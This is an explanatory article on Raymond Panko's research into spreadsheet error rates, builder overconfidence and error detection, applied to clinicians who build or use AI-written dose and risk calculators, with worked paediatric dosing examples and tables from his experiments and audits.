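# Panko's spreadsheet error research and clinicians who rely on AI-written calculators

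## Spreadsheets, calculators and AI-written code in patient care

An AI-written clinical calculator is a spreadsheet, script or small app that calculates a number for use in patient care, using formulas or code that an AI model wrote at a clinician's request. Such tools are only a few years old, but people with no software training have made tools for their own work since the first spreadsheet programs. Researchers have measured for decades how often the results are wrong, mostly in business.

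In a hypothetical case, a doctor on a children's ward is tired of calculating doses of a liquid medicine by hand and asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet that converts a patient's weight into a volume. The doctor gives the chatbot the dose, 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the strength of the liquid, 24 milligrams per millilitre. A few minutes later the spreadsheet is open on the ward computer, and for a weight of 18 kilograms it correctly returns 11.25 millilitres. That speed is realistic. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026) describes a calculator for the interval between eye injections that took less than fifteen minutes to build.

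### What a clinical calculator does

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells. Some hold values that a person types in, and others hold formulas that compute values from other cells. In the ward doctor's file, one formula multiplies the weight by 15 to get 270 milligrams. The formula in the last cell, the only one the doctor reads, divides 270 by 24 to get the volume.

A mistake at any step therefore produces an ordinary-looking number at the bottom of the sheet. If a nurse enters the child's weight in pounds, 40 instead of 18, the sheet returns 25 millilitres with no warning. If the medicine has a maximum single dose of 1,000 milligrams and the doctor never mentioned it, the sheet works for every small child on the ward but gives 1,350 milligrams for a teenager who weighs 90 kilograms. A script or a web app also calculates in chained steps, using lines of code instead of cells, but the user usually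 cannot see the intermediate steps.

A clinical calculator is any tool that turns patient data into a number used in care, such as a dose, a risk score or a treatment interval. Doctors rely on them heavily. In *Use of mHealth Apps by General and Family Medicine Physicians in Portugal*, 111 of 120 family doctors reported using health apps for calculators and clinical assessment tools, the most common purpose reported.

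### Asking for a number and asking for a tool

Talk of "doctors using AI for calculations" tends to run together three acts that fail in different ways.

A clinician can ask a chatbot for a number directly instead of asking it to write a calculator. The answer applies to one patient, and the chatbot may answer the same question differently the next day.

A clinician can instead ask for a tool that computes the number, as the ward doctor did. The tool then uses the same formula for every later patient, so an error in the formula affects all of them until somebody notices. But because the formula doesn't change, someone can test it once, before anyone depends on it.

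A clinician can also use a tool that a colleague made with AI. The clinician never saw the colleague's request to the AI, does not know what it left out, and may not know that AI was involved.

*AgentMD* describes a research system of the same name that built 2,164 clinical calculators from published medical papers and then, as a separate task, chose the right ones for a given patient. Using its calculators, the system got 87.7% of risk predictions right, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4, a general model from 2023. These figures don't show how well current models do arithmetic, but they do show that evidence about a chatbot's answers can't substitute for evidence about the tools a model writes.

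Research on spreadsheet errors applies to tools, so what follows covers the calculators that clinicians request or pass to each other. It mentions one-off chatbot answers only for comparison.

### Clinical calculators before AI

End-user development means making spreadsheets or software for your own work when your job is something else. It has been common in medicine, but it is harder to establish how clinicians used what was made. *The Role of Spreadsheets in Clinical Decision Support* (Thorne, 2018) provides the closest evidence. It surveyed people who used the calculators of the Medical Algorithms Company, known as Medal.

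Medal once offered 13,500 calculators, covering 45 medical specialties, as spreadsheets that anyone could download. Part of the attraction was that clinicians could adapt them. The company eventually decided that spreadsheets were too open to error, piracy and misinterpretation, and moved its calculators into a database that controls what users can enter. By 2018 it had about 24,000 calculators, from body mass index to the amount of antivenom for a rattlesnake bite. The company still used spreadsheets as prototypes. Staff turned a published algorithm into a written guideline and then into a spreadsheet, which a clinical expert reviewed. Staff also tested every path from input to output, along with extreme values. A programmer then rebuilt the logic in the database, and the clinical team checked that version against the prototype.

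Medal invited its users to take the survey through its home page and a weekly email. About 40,000 people had registered with the site, and 150 responded over about four months. Of the respondents, 78% were clinicians, nurses, medical students or other health professionals. They were a small, self-selected group, probably keener on calculators than most of their colleagues. Thorne, who lists Medal as an affiliation, presents the work as a scoping survey.

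More than three-quarters of respondents had no training in such tools or had taught themselves. To validate a result, 44% said they checked it against the medical literature, 18% asked colleagues and 6% asked a superior, while 28% accepted that the calculator was correct. Most respondents (66%) said their organisations set no standards for using the calculators, while 16% reported informal, unwritten guidelines, 14% basic written standards and 5% detailed ones. The share who relied on the calculators for day-to-day decisions is 30% in Thorne's results but 42% in the discussion, and the paper does not explain the difference.

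The 28% who took the answer on trust were not reckless, because an expert had reviewed the calculator and Medal's staff had tested it twice. The same habit is more worrying when nobody has reviewed or tested the calculator and the hospital has no rules on the subject. Thorne's survey cannot show what happens then because, as Thorne points out, it covered people who used calculators and nobody who built them. It is therefore most relevant to clinicians who open a colleague's file and least relevant to ward doctors who ask an AI to write a calculator.

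### How clinicians build tools with AI

In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for making software by describing it to an AI model in ordinary language, often without reading the code. Writers disagree about whether the term applies only when the code goes unreviewed. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi (2026), in *The VIBE-HI framework*, reserve it for people who do not review the code, and *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise defines it by the absence of line-by-line inspection. Ong and colleagues apply it to a spectrum of practices, up to careful collaboration with the model. This looser usage is now common in medicine, so when a clinician is said to have vibe coded a calculator, readers can't tell whether anybody looked at the formulas.

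Ong and colleagues distinguish three routes. The simplest is an ordinary chatbot, which returns code that the user copies into a file and runs. Eye surgeons in South Korea did this in 2024, and their calculator is the closest published match to the ward doctor's dose calculator. *Codeless Development of a Customized SMILE Nomogram Using a Large Language Model* (Jun, Ryu and Yoo, 2025) describes the calculator, which gives settings for a laser that corrects short sight. Each surgical centre needs its own formulas because equipment and patients differ. The surgeons gave ChatGPT-4 measurements from past operations, had it fit the formulas by linear regression, and then had it write a web page that applies them to a new patient. The dataset covered 1,268 eyes, a quarter of which they held back for testing.

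The surgeons did no coding or mathematics during development, but they later checked the formulas against two conventional statistics programs. Although ChatGPT-4 had picked somewhat different variables, its prediction errors did not differ significantly from those of the other two. This check was more rigorous than most home-made tools are likely to get, but it needed people who could run the statistics programs, and it tested the formulas only on patients from the surgeons' own centre.

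Browser platforms such as Replit and Lovable write an app from the user's description and run it immediately, so the user doesn't have to copy any code. In *I'm a GP who's built 10 apps*, Blashki (2025), a family doctor and public health researcher in Melbourne, reports building most of them in two or three days each with Replit's AI agent, and admits to not fully understanding the code. One app helps patients prepare a checklist before a visit. Another compares a doctor's management plan with guidelines, which is much closer to a clinical decision.

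The third route is the coding agent, a program such as Claude Code or Codex that plans, writes, runs and corrects software with little help. In *Imaging fellow tries vibe coding to solve radiology challenges*, Carey interviews the radiologist Kaustav Bera, who describes five example tools that a group at Case Western Reserve University made this way, including a radiation dose reference and a dashboard for the safe use of contrast agents. The group warned that nobody had checked the tools thoroughly for errors. Bera advises keeping such tools in research and out of diagnosis.

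Some of these projects reach patients and then stop. *Physician-Led AI Development in Primary Care* (Nassehi, 2026) describes a chatbot that took patients' histories before a consultation. Nassehi, a doctor in Norway with no formal training in software engineering, built it and used it with about 20 people over a month, then gave it up because it was too much work to run and simpler alternatives existed. *The demo works. That's the easy part* (2026), from the newsletter Loading Dose AI, describes a cardiologist who built a working patient app in a week and then wrote a journal article about everything the demonstration had left out.

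Whole departments have also begun to build software with AI. Medical physicists, who look after the radiation side of cancer treatment, have long written in-house software. Wang, Aramburu Núñez and colleagues (2026), in *AI‐assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management*, used AI to write a program that tracks radioactive implants. Team members with minimal coding experience could then modify it. Singh, Balavignesh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-Led Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, offer clinicians a five-level course in building applications without conventional programming.

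### How many clinicians do this

There is no known count of the clinicians who build their own tools with AI. In July 2026, Alqheedan and Alzughaibi listed such a census among the work still to be done, to replace what they call "scattered case reports".

The nearest figure comes from a vendor survey, Paubox's *The 2026 benchmark for building with AI in healthcare* (2026). Of the 151 healthcare leaders surveyed in July 2026, 38% reported that clinical staff at their organisation build things with AI coding assistants. IT staff did so at 84% of the organisations and professional developers at 58%. Paubox surveyed only organisations that already use such assistants, so the share across healthcare as a whole is presumably lower. The figure also measures organisations rather than clinicians, so a hospital where one registrar builds things counts the same as a hospital where fifty do. The list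 of things built includes data integrations and patient portals but not calculators.

Clinicians' use of AI to answer questions is far better documented. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (October 2026) describes a study of 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who sent 270 million queries over two and a half years to OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of the 1,692 physicians surveyed said they used at least one AI application in their practice. Summarizing research was the most common use, and none of the uses named in the results was building software.

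Usage records may also miss clinicians who build their own calculators because of how conversations are assigned to occupations. In *How are doctors across specialties using commercial large language models?*, researchers attributed 5,998 of a million conversations with the AI model Claude to medical doctors by matching conversations to the standard tasks of each occupation. Writing code is not a standard task for doctors, so a paediatrician who asked for a dose calculator could easily have been counted as a programmer.

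The practice exists in several specialties, and people are teaching it, but no one knows how common it is. The published examples probably make these tools look more reliable than they usually are, since a clinician who writes a tool up for a journal has more reason than most to check it first.

### Panko's research and the question it raises

Raymond Panko, a professor of information technology management at the University of Hawaiʻi, studied spreadsheet errors from the early 1990s into the 2010s. He ran experiments in which people built spreadsheets from a written problem or searched for errors in someone else's spreadsheet. He also collected results from other researchers' experiments and from audits of spreadsheets in use. Broadly, he found that people make errors at a fairly steady rate, miss many of them when they check, and are much too confident in their spreadsheets. Panko described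 spreadsheets as the dark matter of corporate computing, because organisations depend on so many that they do not know about. Thorne borrowed the phrase in 2018 and suggested that decision tools might become the dark matter of clinical computing.

The people Panko studied wrote their own spreadsheet formulas, so it is unclear whether his findings apply to people like the ward doctor, who accept formulas written for them.

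Some of Panko's findings may apply to clinicians who use AI-written calculators, while others may not. An AI model may well make fewer slips than a tired doctor when multiplying a weight by a dose, in which case Panko's error rates would be a poor guide to AI-written calculators. But the doctor still decides what to ask for, including whether to mention the maximum dose, and how closely to check the result before using it on a child. Panko's findings about checking and confidence could therefore apply even if his error rates do not. No known study measures errors, confidence and checking together in clinicians who use AI-written calculators, so any answer has to draw on research into other people whose work only partly resembles a ward doctor's.

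## How often people build spreadsheets that give wrong answers

In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), Panko wrote that "spreadsheet programs are not error-prone. People are error prone." He based this on general research into human error. During the 1980s, researchers in different fields found that people err at nearly the same rate on tasks that are about equally demanding. The base error rate, which is the long-run number of errors per 100 actions, is usually between 1% and 5% for mental work that is simple but not trivial, such as doing a calculation or writing a line of code.

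Some of the best records of errors come from software companies, where teams inspect code and write down what they find. Panko cites four large collections, covering around 10,000 inspections. The lowest error rate, 1.9% of lines, comes from a set of more than 6,000 inspections, and the highest, 3.7%, from 2.5 million lines of code at AT&T. Spreadsheet builders do about as well as programmers. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone built spreadsheets from written problems, and on average 3.9% of their cells were wrong.

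The 3.9% covers finished spreadsheets. People get about 10% of formulas wrong as they enter them (Panko 2008, *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*), but they catch most of those errors before they finish. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko 2000) lists error rates from 1.1% to 17% for finished spreadsheets built by one person. The rates vary partly because researchers counted different things. The 17% applies only to formulas that link one worksheet to another, which are probably harder than most.

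In *Thinking is Bad* (2008), Panko puts human accuracy at 99.5% to 99.8% for mechanical actions such as typing and pointing at a cell, but at only 95% to 98% for writing a formula, a sentence or a line of code. If he is right, a clinician who writes formulas by hand gains no accuracy just by moving them from a spreadsheet into a web app. Panko thought spreadsheet studies with different results would certainly have been wrong, an awkward position for a researcher because it leaves little room for contrary evidence.

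### One wrong cell is enough

Getting 96 cells right out of 100 sounds respectable. But one wrong cell anywhere in the chain can spoil the answer at the bottom. If e is the chance that any one cell is wrong, then 1 − e is the chance that it is right, and (1 − e)^N is the chance that N cells are all right. The chance of at least one error is therefore:

E = 1 − (1 − e)^N

*Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2008) prints this formula with a plus sign inside the brackets, but its worked figures fit the minus sign. N counts only the cells that feed the answer, and Panko generally counts a formula once even if the builder copies it down a column.

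| Cells that feed the answer | Chance of an error if 1% of cells are wrong | Chance of an error if 3.9% of cells are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 8% |
| 10 | 10% | 33% |
| 25 | 22% | 63% |
| 100 | 63% | 98% |

The ward doctor's dose spreadsheet has two formulas. If the doctor had written them by hand, Panko's laboratory average would imply about a one in 13 chance that at least one was wrong. For a risk score with ten formulas, the chance would be one in three.

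Panko was mostly worried about corporate spreadsheets, which often contain thousands of formulas. At that size, an error is almost certain whether the error rate per formula is 1% or 4%. Many clinical calculators have only about ten formulas, and for a calculator that small the same difference raises the chance of an error from 10% to 33%. Panko sometimes overlooked this effect of size. In *Hitting the Wall* (1996), he wrote that a 1% error rate over only ten or twenty cells brings the chance of an error very close to 100%, but his own formula gives 10% for ten cells and 18% for twenty.

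The formula also assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one cell doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. But real errors can cluster. A doctor who misreads a guideline may get three related formulas wrong, while a colleague who reads it correctly gets all three right. When errors cluster, fewer spreadsheets contain an error than the formula predicts from the same average rate. The error rate also depends on how researchers count. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) notes that in one audit of 50 business spreadsheets, a single error affected about ten cells on average. Panko tried to avoid counting the same error repeatedly by recording it only in the cell where it began.

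One of his experiments provides a rough check. Its problem needed 25 cells, counting inputs as well as formulas, and 1.7% of the cells were wrong. The error formula predicts that about 35% of the spreadsheets would contain an error, and 38% did. The bunching of errors in the same spreadsheets made little difference because hardly anyone made more than one.

### Building a wall, and what people leave out

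Panko designed the problem in that experiment to be easy. He wanted to know whether earlier participants had made so many errors only because they lacked the accounting knowledge for the task. In the new problem, known as the Wall task, participants prepare a bid to build a wall out of either lava rock or brick. The wall is 20 feet long, 6 feet tall and 2 feet thick. A crew of two will work three eight-hour days at $10 an hour each, plus 20% for fringe benefits. Brick costs $2 per cubic foot and lava rock $3, and the bid must include a 30% profit margin.

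Seventy-two business students took home a spreadsheet problem that asked for two bids, one for brick and one for lava rock. They had 45 minutes to solve it. The correct bids were $1,373 for brick and $1,685 for lava rock, and 27 students got the problem wrong. Those 27 rated it no harder than the others did. They made 30 errors, 11 of which came from forgetting that the crew had two people. That mistake halves the labour cost and lowers the brick bid to $998, which still looks plausible.

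Panko and his colleague Richard Halverson sorted errors like these into three kinds. Each has an equivalent in the ward doctor's spreadsheet.

A mechanical error is a slip in typing or pointing. If the doctor types the liquid's strength as 42 milligrams per millilitre instead of 24, the dose for an 18-kilogram child comes out at 6.4 millilitres instead of 11.25.

A logic error is a wrong formula that comes from misunderstanding either the subject or just the mathematics. Suppose the doctor remembers the 1,000-milligram maximum dose but applies it to the last cell, which is in millilitres. No patient will need 1,000 millilitres, so the limit never takes effect. The sheet shows the nurse a dose of 56 millilitres for a 90-kilogram teenager, when the maximum is about 42.

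An omission error is something missing from the spreadsheet, such as a maximum dose. Omissions are especially worrying because there is no wrong formula to notice, and people who check spreadsheets tend to miss them.

The frequency of each kind of error depends heavily on the problem. In Panko's other standard problem, Galumpke, people build a two-year income forecast for a small company. Panko and Halverson (2001) used a version of it in *An Experiment In Collaborative Spreadsheet Development* to compare students working alone with groups of three. The table compares their results with those from a later Wall experiment by Panko and Ralph Sprague and from another set of income forecasts, built by 82 people.

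| Problem | Mechanical | Logic | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income forecast (Panko and Halverson) | 23% | 45% | 31% |
| Wall (Panko and Sprague) | 3% | 44% | 53% |
| Income forecast (82 builders) | 41% | 28% | 21% |

The large share of omissions in the Wall experiment is partly due to the problem's wording. It packs the crew size, the number of days and the hours per day into two short sentences, which Panko thought had overloaded people's memory. A dosing guideline that puts age bands, weight limits and kidney function in one paragraph might well overload a doctor's memory too, although this is a guess.

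The 41% for mechanical errors combines two kinds of mistake. When Panko re-examined that collection, he found that slips of the hand made up 19% of all errors and lapses of memory made up 22%. Many of the lapses occurred while people were reading off a series of unit costs. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko (2010) used a different scheme to classify 97 errors in student income forecasts. They judged that in 84% of cases, the builder had the wrong plan before typing anything. Careful typing would therefore have prevented only a minority of the errors in these experiments.

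Sorting errors this way works well in a laboratory, where researchers know the right answer. In one early experiment, Panko and Halverson independently identified the same 209 errors and disagreed about how to classify only one, which three students had made. Classification works much less well on a spreadsheet already in use. Powell, Lawson and Baker point out in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2007) that an auditor who finds a wrong formula can rarely tell whether the builder was careless, didn't know the subject or didn't know the software. They also define "omission" more narrowly than Panko does, as a formula that refers to a blank cell, so the ward doctor's missing maximum dose would not count as an omission under their definition.

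### Students, professionals and experience

Most of these numbers come from studies of students. In *Improving Methodology in Spreadsheet Error Research*, Panko warned that this reliance on students could turn the field into "the science of sophomores." He also complained that researchers kept reusing a handful of problems and that people made too few errors on the Wall task for it to be very informative.

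In a 1987 experiment that Panko often cites, Brown and Gould asked nine highly experienced spreadsheet developers to build three spreadsheets each. Of the 27 spreadsheets, 63% contained errors, and every developer made at least one error.

Panko and Sprague compared novices and experienced users directly, by giving the Wall task to three groups:

| Group | People | Spreadsheets with an error | Cells with an error |
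|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 102 | 35% | 2.2% |
| MBA students with little or no development experience | 26 | 35% | 2.1% |
| MBA students with at least 250 hours of development experience | 17 | 24% | 1.1% |

The experienced group made errors at half the rate of the others, although Panko later described the three error rates as "almost identical". The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 17 people in the experienced group, the experiment could easily have missed a real halving. Panko says elsewhere that inexperienced people commonly make about twice as many errors as experienced ones, and that the rate stops falling much after roughly six months of practice. Experience may therefore halve the error rate, but it certainly doesn't bring it to zero. At half the laboratory average of 3.9%, a ten-formula calculator would still have an 18% chance of containing an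 error.

Clinicians may be beginners with spreadsheets but experts in the subject the spreadsheet covers. The closest comparison is the first Galumpke experiment, which Panko summarises. General business students working alone got 5.5% of cells wrong, while accounting and finance students, who knew the subject, got 3.1% wrong. If medicine works the same way, clinicians who build a calculator for their own specialty should make fewer errors than Panko's typical student, but still enough to matter.

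Working with other people helped more than experience did. In the 2001 experiment, Panko and Halverson found that groups of three made 78% fewer errors than students working alone. Of the solo students' spreadsheets, 86% contained an error, compared with 27% of the groups'. A doctor who builds a calculator alone between patients doesn't have that help and may also be under stress. Panko reproduces a table by Swain and Guttman, who estimated that moderately high stress makes skilled people err five times as often in diagnosis and decision-making, and novices ten times as often. Those estimates are for human error in general, not spreadsheet errors specifically.

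In *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) argue that researchers should be extremely careful about applying laboratory error rates to business. Companies' spreadsheets are usually large, and teams develop them over a long time and use them repeatedly, whereas in an experiment one person quickly builds a small spreadsheet and hardly uses it afterwards.

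For a bank's financial model this is a serious problem. It is much less serious for a clinician's calculator, which, like the spreadsheets in the experiments, is built quickly by one person and is often small. But the clinician will use the calculator repeatedly and has far more reason to be careful than the students in the first Wall experiment, who knew they would get full credit as long as they tried. Even so, when companies inspected code written by professional programmers, 1.9% to 3.7% of lines were wrong.

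### Errors in spreadsheets that people rely on

Panko's most quoted figure is that 94% of 85 spreadsheets in real use contained errors. He got it by combining six sets of audits.

Those 85 spreadsheets were not a random sample. Seventy-five came from commercial audits, including 23 audited by the accounting firm Coopers and Lybrand and 22 by KPMG. Another seven had been submitted to the British tax authorities with tax returns. Companies presumably don't pay to audit small, simple spreadsheets, so the sample probably leans towards large, complicated ones. The largest set, from a study by Lawrence and Lee, consisted of 30 project-financing models with an average of 2,182 distinct formulas.

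The 94% is unsurprising for spreadsheets of that size. If only one formula in a thousand were wrong, a model with 2,182 formulas would still have an 89% chance of containing an error. The figure is good evidence that large spreadsheets nearly always contain mistakes, but we can infer almost nothing from it about a calculator with ten formulas.

The auditors also used different rules for what to count. According to Panko, Coopers and Lybrand counted only spreadsheets whose results were off by at least 5%, and KPMG counted only major errors, so both may have understated how many spreadsheets contained any error. When Panko included older audits in 2000, the overall share of spreadsheets with errors was 24%. Most of those spreadsheets came from one 1992 tax study, which reported only errors large enough to require extra tax. Panko reasonably set the older audits aside because their methods were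 unlikely to catch most errors, but this also removed the lowest results.

Powell and colleagues closely examined another of Panko's averages, a cell error rate of 5.2% across 43 audited spreadsheets. Thirty of these were Lawrence and Lee's models, with a reported rate of 6.9%. That figure was the share of formulas about which auditors had raised an "issue" with the developer, not an error rate. It also came from the first version of each model, which the developers then revised six times on average. Several of the other sources were unpublished, and most gave little or no account of how they defined or found errors. Powell and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet reliably estimate how common errors are, not that errors are rare. Panko's 2016 table no longer gives a cell error rate for Lawrence and Lee's models.

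When the same three researchers audited 50 spreadsheets themselves, they found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on how they defined an error. This is well below the laboratory average of 3.9%.

Panko replied that the auditors had missed a lot of errors. Aurigemma and Panko point out that the auditors spent an average of 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet, including running checking software and recording the results. In Panko's experience, a commercial inspection takes a team of three to five people about 50 hours each. The auditors also never spoke to the people who had built the spreadsheets, which makes it hard to notice that something is missing or that the whole approach is wrong. Powell and colleagues partly concede Panko's point, saying they sometimes accepted a suspicious formula because they couldn't be sure it was wrong.

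The reply is convincing up to a point, but Panko made similar arguments about other low results. When a tax audit found errors in only 0.4% of cells, he suggested that the accounting had been simple and the builders careful, and added that the auditors' method probably could not catch most errors. He may well have been right each time. Having several people inspect the same spreadsheets separately would settle the question, because the overlap between their lists would give an estimate of how many errors they had all missed. Panko recommended this, and wrote in 2016 that no study of spreadsheets in use had done it.

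Slower inspections don't support the laboratory average either. The three spreadsheets that Panko thought auditors had examined most thoroughly had error rates of 1.2%, 2.2% and 2.5%, though those auditors presumably missed some errors too. Most of this evidence fits an error rate of 1% to 4% for formulas that people write by hand. At that rate, a ten-formula calculator has between about a one in ten and a one in three chance of containing at least one error.

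### How much the errors change the result

A wrong cell doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. Powell and colleagues studied this in a second project, using 25 spreadsheets from five organisations. Two researchers audited each spreadsheet separately and then went through every suspected problem with the person who had built it, which addresses much of Panko's criticism of their earlier audit. But the builders were volunteers who chose which spreadsheet to submit, and they were instructed to pick one they understood well.

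The researchers raised 381 issues, but after the interviews only 117 counted as errors, which is another reason to distrust an error rate based on issues. Nine of the 25 spreadsheets had no errors. Of the 117 errors, 47 did not affect any result. The other 70 changed a number, and the researchers could calculate the percentage change for 66 of them. The change was under 10% for 47 of those 66, but four errors changed a result by more than 100%. The largest error in money terms was over $100 million.

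Five of the nine clean spreadsheets came from one small consulting company, where Powell and colleagues found highly educated staff and a culture that demanded excellence. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008) argues that nobody produces a large error-free spreadsheet by chance, so the company must have tested its work cell by cell or used some other process unknown to researchers. Panko might have suspected that the auditors had missed something. Still, these five spreadsheets are the best evidence against the idea that every large spreadsheet contains errors.

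The researchers did not measure it, but their impression was that the care people took had little to do with what was at stake. One of the best spreadsheets in the study scheduled nurses and doctors at a medical practice, where a mistake would at worst have given somebody two shifts in a row. Some of the worst calculated a financial firm's tax liabilities, which ran into billions of dollars. This is a reason not to assume that clinicians will build a dose calculator more carefully than a rota.

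Serious errors seem to be much rarer than errors in general. Panko reports that "show stopper" errors occur in only about 5% of spreadsheets, a figure based largely on interviews with professional auditors. Powell and colleagues likewise found few errors that the builders thought would have made a spreadsheet useless.

An error may be more likely to matter in a dose calculator than in a business spreadsheet. Many of the business spreadsheets studied calculated hundreds or thousands of results, so an error could affect only results that nobody cared about. A dose calculator has one result, and nearly every formula feeds into it.

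The other reason is that the harmless errors were often harmless only by coincidence. A formula referred to the wrong cell, but that cell happened to contain the same number as the right one. Such an error does no harm in a budget that somebody uses once, but a clinical calculator gets new numbers with every patient. If a formula uses a patient's actual weight where it should use a separately entered ideal weight, it will give the right dose only for patients whose two weights are the same.

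## How confident builders are, and how many errors checking finds

An error rate of a few per cent would do less harm if people doubted their own spreadsheets and checked them. Brown and Gould's 1987 experiment with nine experienced developers was one of the earliest to measure builders' confidence. On average, the developers were "quite confident", although 17 of their 27 spreadsheets were wrong.

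"Quite confident" was the fourth point on a five-point scale, and Panko notes that it may have meant only moderate confidence. In his 2016 review, he reports that 44% of the spreadsheets (12 of the 27) had errors other than omissions. Another five were wrong only because something was missing.

### Asking for a percentage

In two experiments reported in 2003, Panko asked builders to estimate the probability that they had made an error, so that he could compare their confidence directly with the results.

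In one of Panko's experiments, 80 students of information systems built a two-year income forecast for a company that sells slow cookers to restaurants. Panko left out accounting and finance students because they knew the subject too well. Thirty-five worked alone, and 45 worked in groups of three that shared a computer.

| | Working alone | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the chance of an error in their own spreadsheet | 18% | 13% |
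| Median estimate | 10% | 5% |
| Spreadsheets that contained an error | 86% | 27% |

The error figures match those in Panko and Halverson's 2001 comparison of solo students and groups, so both papers probably describe the same students.

Overconfidence here means the gap between the chance of error people estimate for their work and the share of such work that is wrong. The gap was 68 percentage points for students working alone and 14 for students working in groups. Students in groups were slightly more confident than those working alone, and their gap was smaller almost entirely because their spreadsheets were more often correct.

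Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. As a task gets harder, people's accuracy falls much more than their confidence. Thorne, Ball and Lawson (2008), in *A novel approach to formulae production and overconfidence measurement to reduce risk*, saw something similar when they asked 57 students to write five increasingly difficult formulas for turning exam marks into grades. On average 80% of the answers were wrong, and the students were overconfident. The same students then tackled the same five problems by giving example marks for each grade instead of a formula. They got 98% of the answers right, and their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. Their earlier practice on the problems must have helped, but it is unlikely to explain such a large change.

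Panko counts all 35 solo students as overconfident because each put the chance of an error in their spreadsheet below 86%, the share that had errors. That is unfair to some of the roughly one in seven who built a correct spreadsheet, since a guess of 10% from one of them wasn't far off. But the students didn't know who was in that minority. When Panko showed one class the results and asked the solo students whether they thought they were among the few who got it right, well over half raised their hands.

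Panko's earlier experiment with the Wall task, in which students prepared a bid for a brick or lava-rock wall, had a similar result. He asked the students 36 questions that might have distinguished those with correct spreadsheets from those with wrong ones. Many did not, including how confident the students were in their spreadsheet's accuracy. If that holds for clinicians, a doctor's certainty about a calculator is poor evidence that it is right.

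### What happened when Panko warned people

Panko's other 2003 experiment tested whether a warning would help. Fifty-five students each built two spreadsheets, the Wall bid and a harder version of the income forecast. Panko told 28 of them, in bold type, that 80% of earlier students had got the forecast wrong and 40% had got the Wall bid wrong. The other 27 weren't given these figures. All the students estimated their chance of making an error, once before starting and again after finishing.

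| | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: estimated chance of error before building | 40% | 60% |
| Forecast: estimated chance of error after building | 30% | 52% |
| Forecast: spreadsheets that were wrong | 85% | 68% |
| Wall: estimated chance of error before building | 34% | 53% |
| Wall: estimated chance of error after building | 31% | 34% |
| Wall: spreadsheets that were wrong | 52% | 46% |
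| Students who got both spreadsheets right | 7% | 25% |

The warning clearly lowered confidence at the start. Averaged over the two tasks, students estimated their chance of error at 37% without a warning and 56% with one. Both groups grew more confident as they worked, and by the end the averages were 31% and 43%, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. On the wall task, the warning had almost no effect on confidence by the time the students finished.

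More than three times as many warned students got everything right, but the evidence for that improvement is weaker than it looks. The result passes the usual 5% threshold only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the direction the researcher predicted. The test statistic, z = −1.78, corresponds to a probability of about 0.04 on that test and about 0.075 on a two-sided test, which counts differences in either direction. The paper's text gives the significance level as 0.40, which would mean that chance alone could easily have produced the improvement. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the paper's table has 0.040, which matches the one-sided result.

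Panko had predicted the direction, so a one-sided test is defensible. But the percentages come from seven of 28 students and two of 27, and with numbers that small an exact test is safer than a z-test. Even a one-sided exact test gives a p-value of about 0.08. Neither task showed a significant improvement on its own.

Panko also makes the remaining overconfidence look worse than it was. He compares the students' estimates with the 93% of unwarned students and 75% of warned students who got at least one of their two spreadsheets wrong, but the students had estimated the chance of an error in each spreadsheet separately. Their estimates should be compared with the share of spreadsheets that were wrong, which averaged 69% for the unwarned students, who had estimated 31%, and 57% for the warned students, who had estimated 43%. The warned students were still overconfident, but much less so than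 anybody in the solo part of the slow-cooker experiment.

Panko also asked the students in this experiment for the chance of an error in a single cell. Their average answer was 12.5%, several times the real rate. At 12.5% per cell, a 25-cell wall bid would have a 96.5% chance of containing an error, and the 42-cell forecast a 99.6% chance. No student's estimate for a whole spreadsheet followed from their estimate for a cell. They seem to have misjudged whole spreadsheets because they didn't realise how quickly small risks add up.

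Justin Goo ran another feedback experiment for a doctoral dissertation at the University of Hawaii in 2002. Panko reports in *Are We Overconfident in Our Understanding of Overconfidence?* that overconfidence fell somewhat in Goo's experiment, but errors did not fall significantly. In the same paper he calls the drop in errors in his own experiment "minimal", whereas in 2003 he had stressed the tripling. The two experiments show that a warning can make people less sure of themselves, but they provide only weak evidence that less confident people build better spreadsheets.

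Doubt may help clinicians by prompting them to have a calculator checked. A doctor who thinks there is a 50% chance of an error has a good reason to ask a colleague to check it, while one who thinks the chance is 5% may not bother. Panko wanted to know whether warned students would test their work more in future, but his experiment couldn't measure that.

### Why builders don't notice their errors

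Panko's explanation for this confidence starts with how people notice mistakes. He relies on C. M. Allwood's 1984 study of students solving statistics problems. Sometimes the students suspected a particular mistake or had a vague sense that something was wrong. At other times they went back over a calculation for no particular reason, which Allwood called a "standard check". Many errors never aroused any suspicion. Panko explains that standard checks often caught such errors, but they still missed many.

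In an earlier study, Allwood and Montgomery (1982), *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, people solved two statistical problems while thinking aloud and caught 25 of their 56 errors. About half of the errors they caught were slips in computation. They most often noticed an error because a calculation had produced an extreme value.

A doctor will also notice a dose of 1,125 millilitres, but most of the wrong answers described so far looked plausible. The $998 bid for a brick wall looked like a reasonable price, and 6.4 millilitres looks as much like a child's dose as 11.25 does. A wrong number in a spreadsheet is nearly always still a number, so it resembles a misspelling that happens to make another word, such as "love" for "live". Panko reports that proofreaders catch only about 70% of those, compared with 85% to 95% of misspellings that aren't words, such as "ther" for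 "there".

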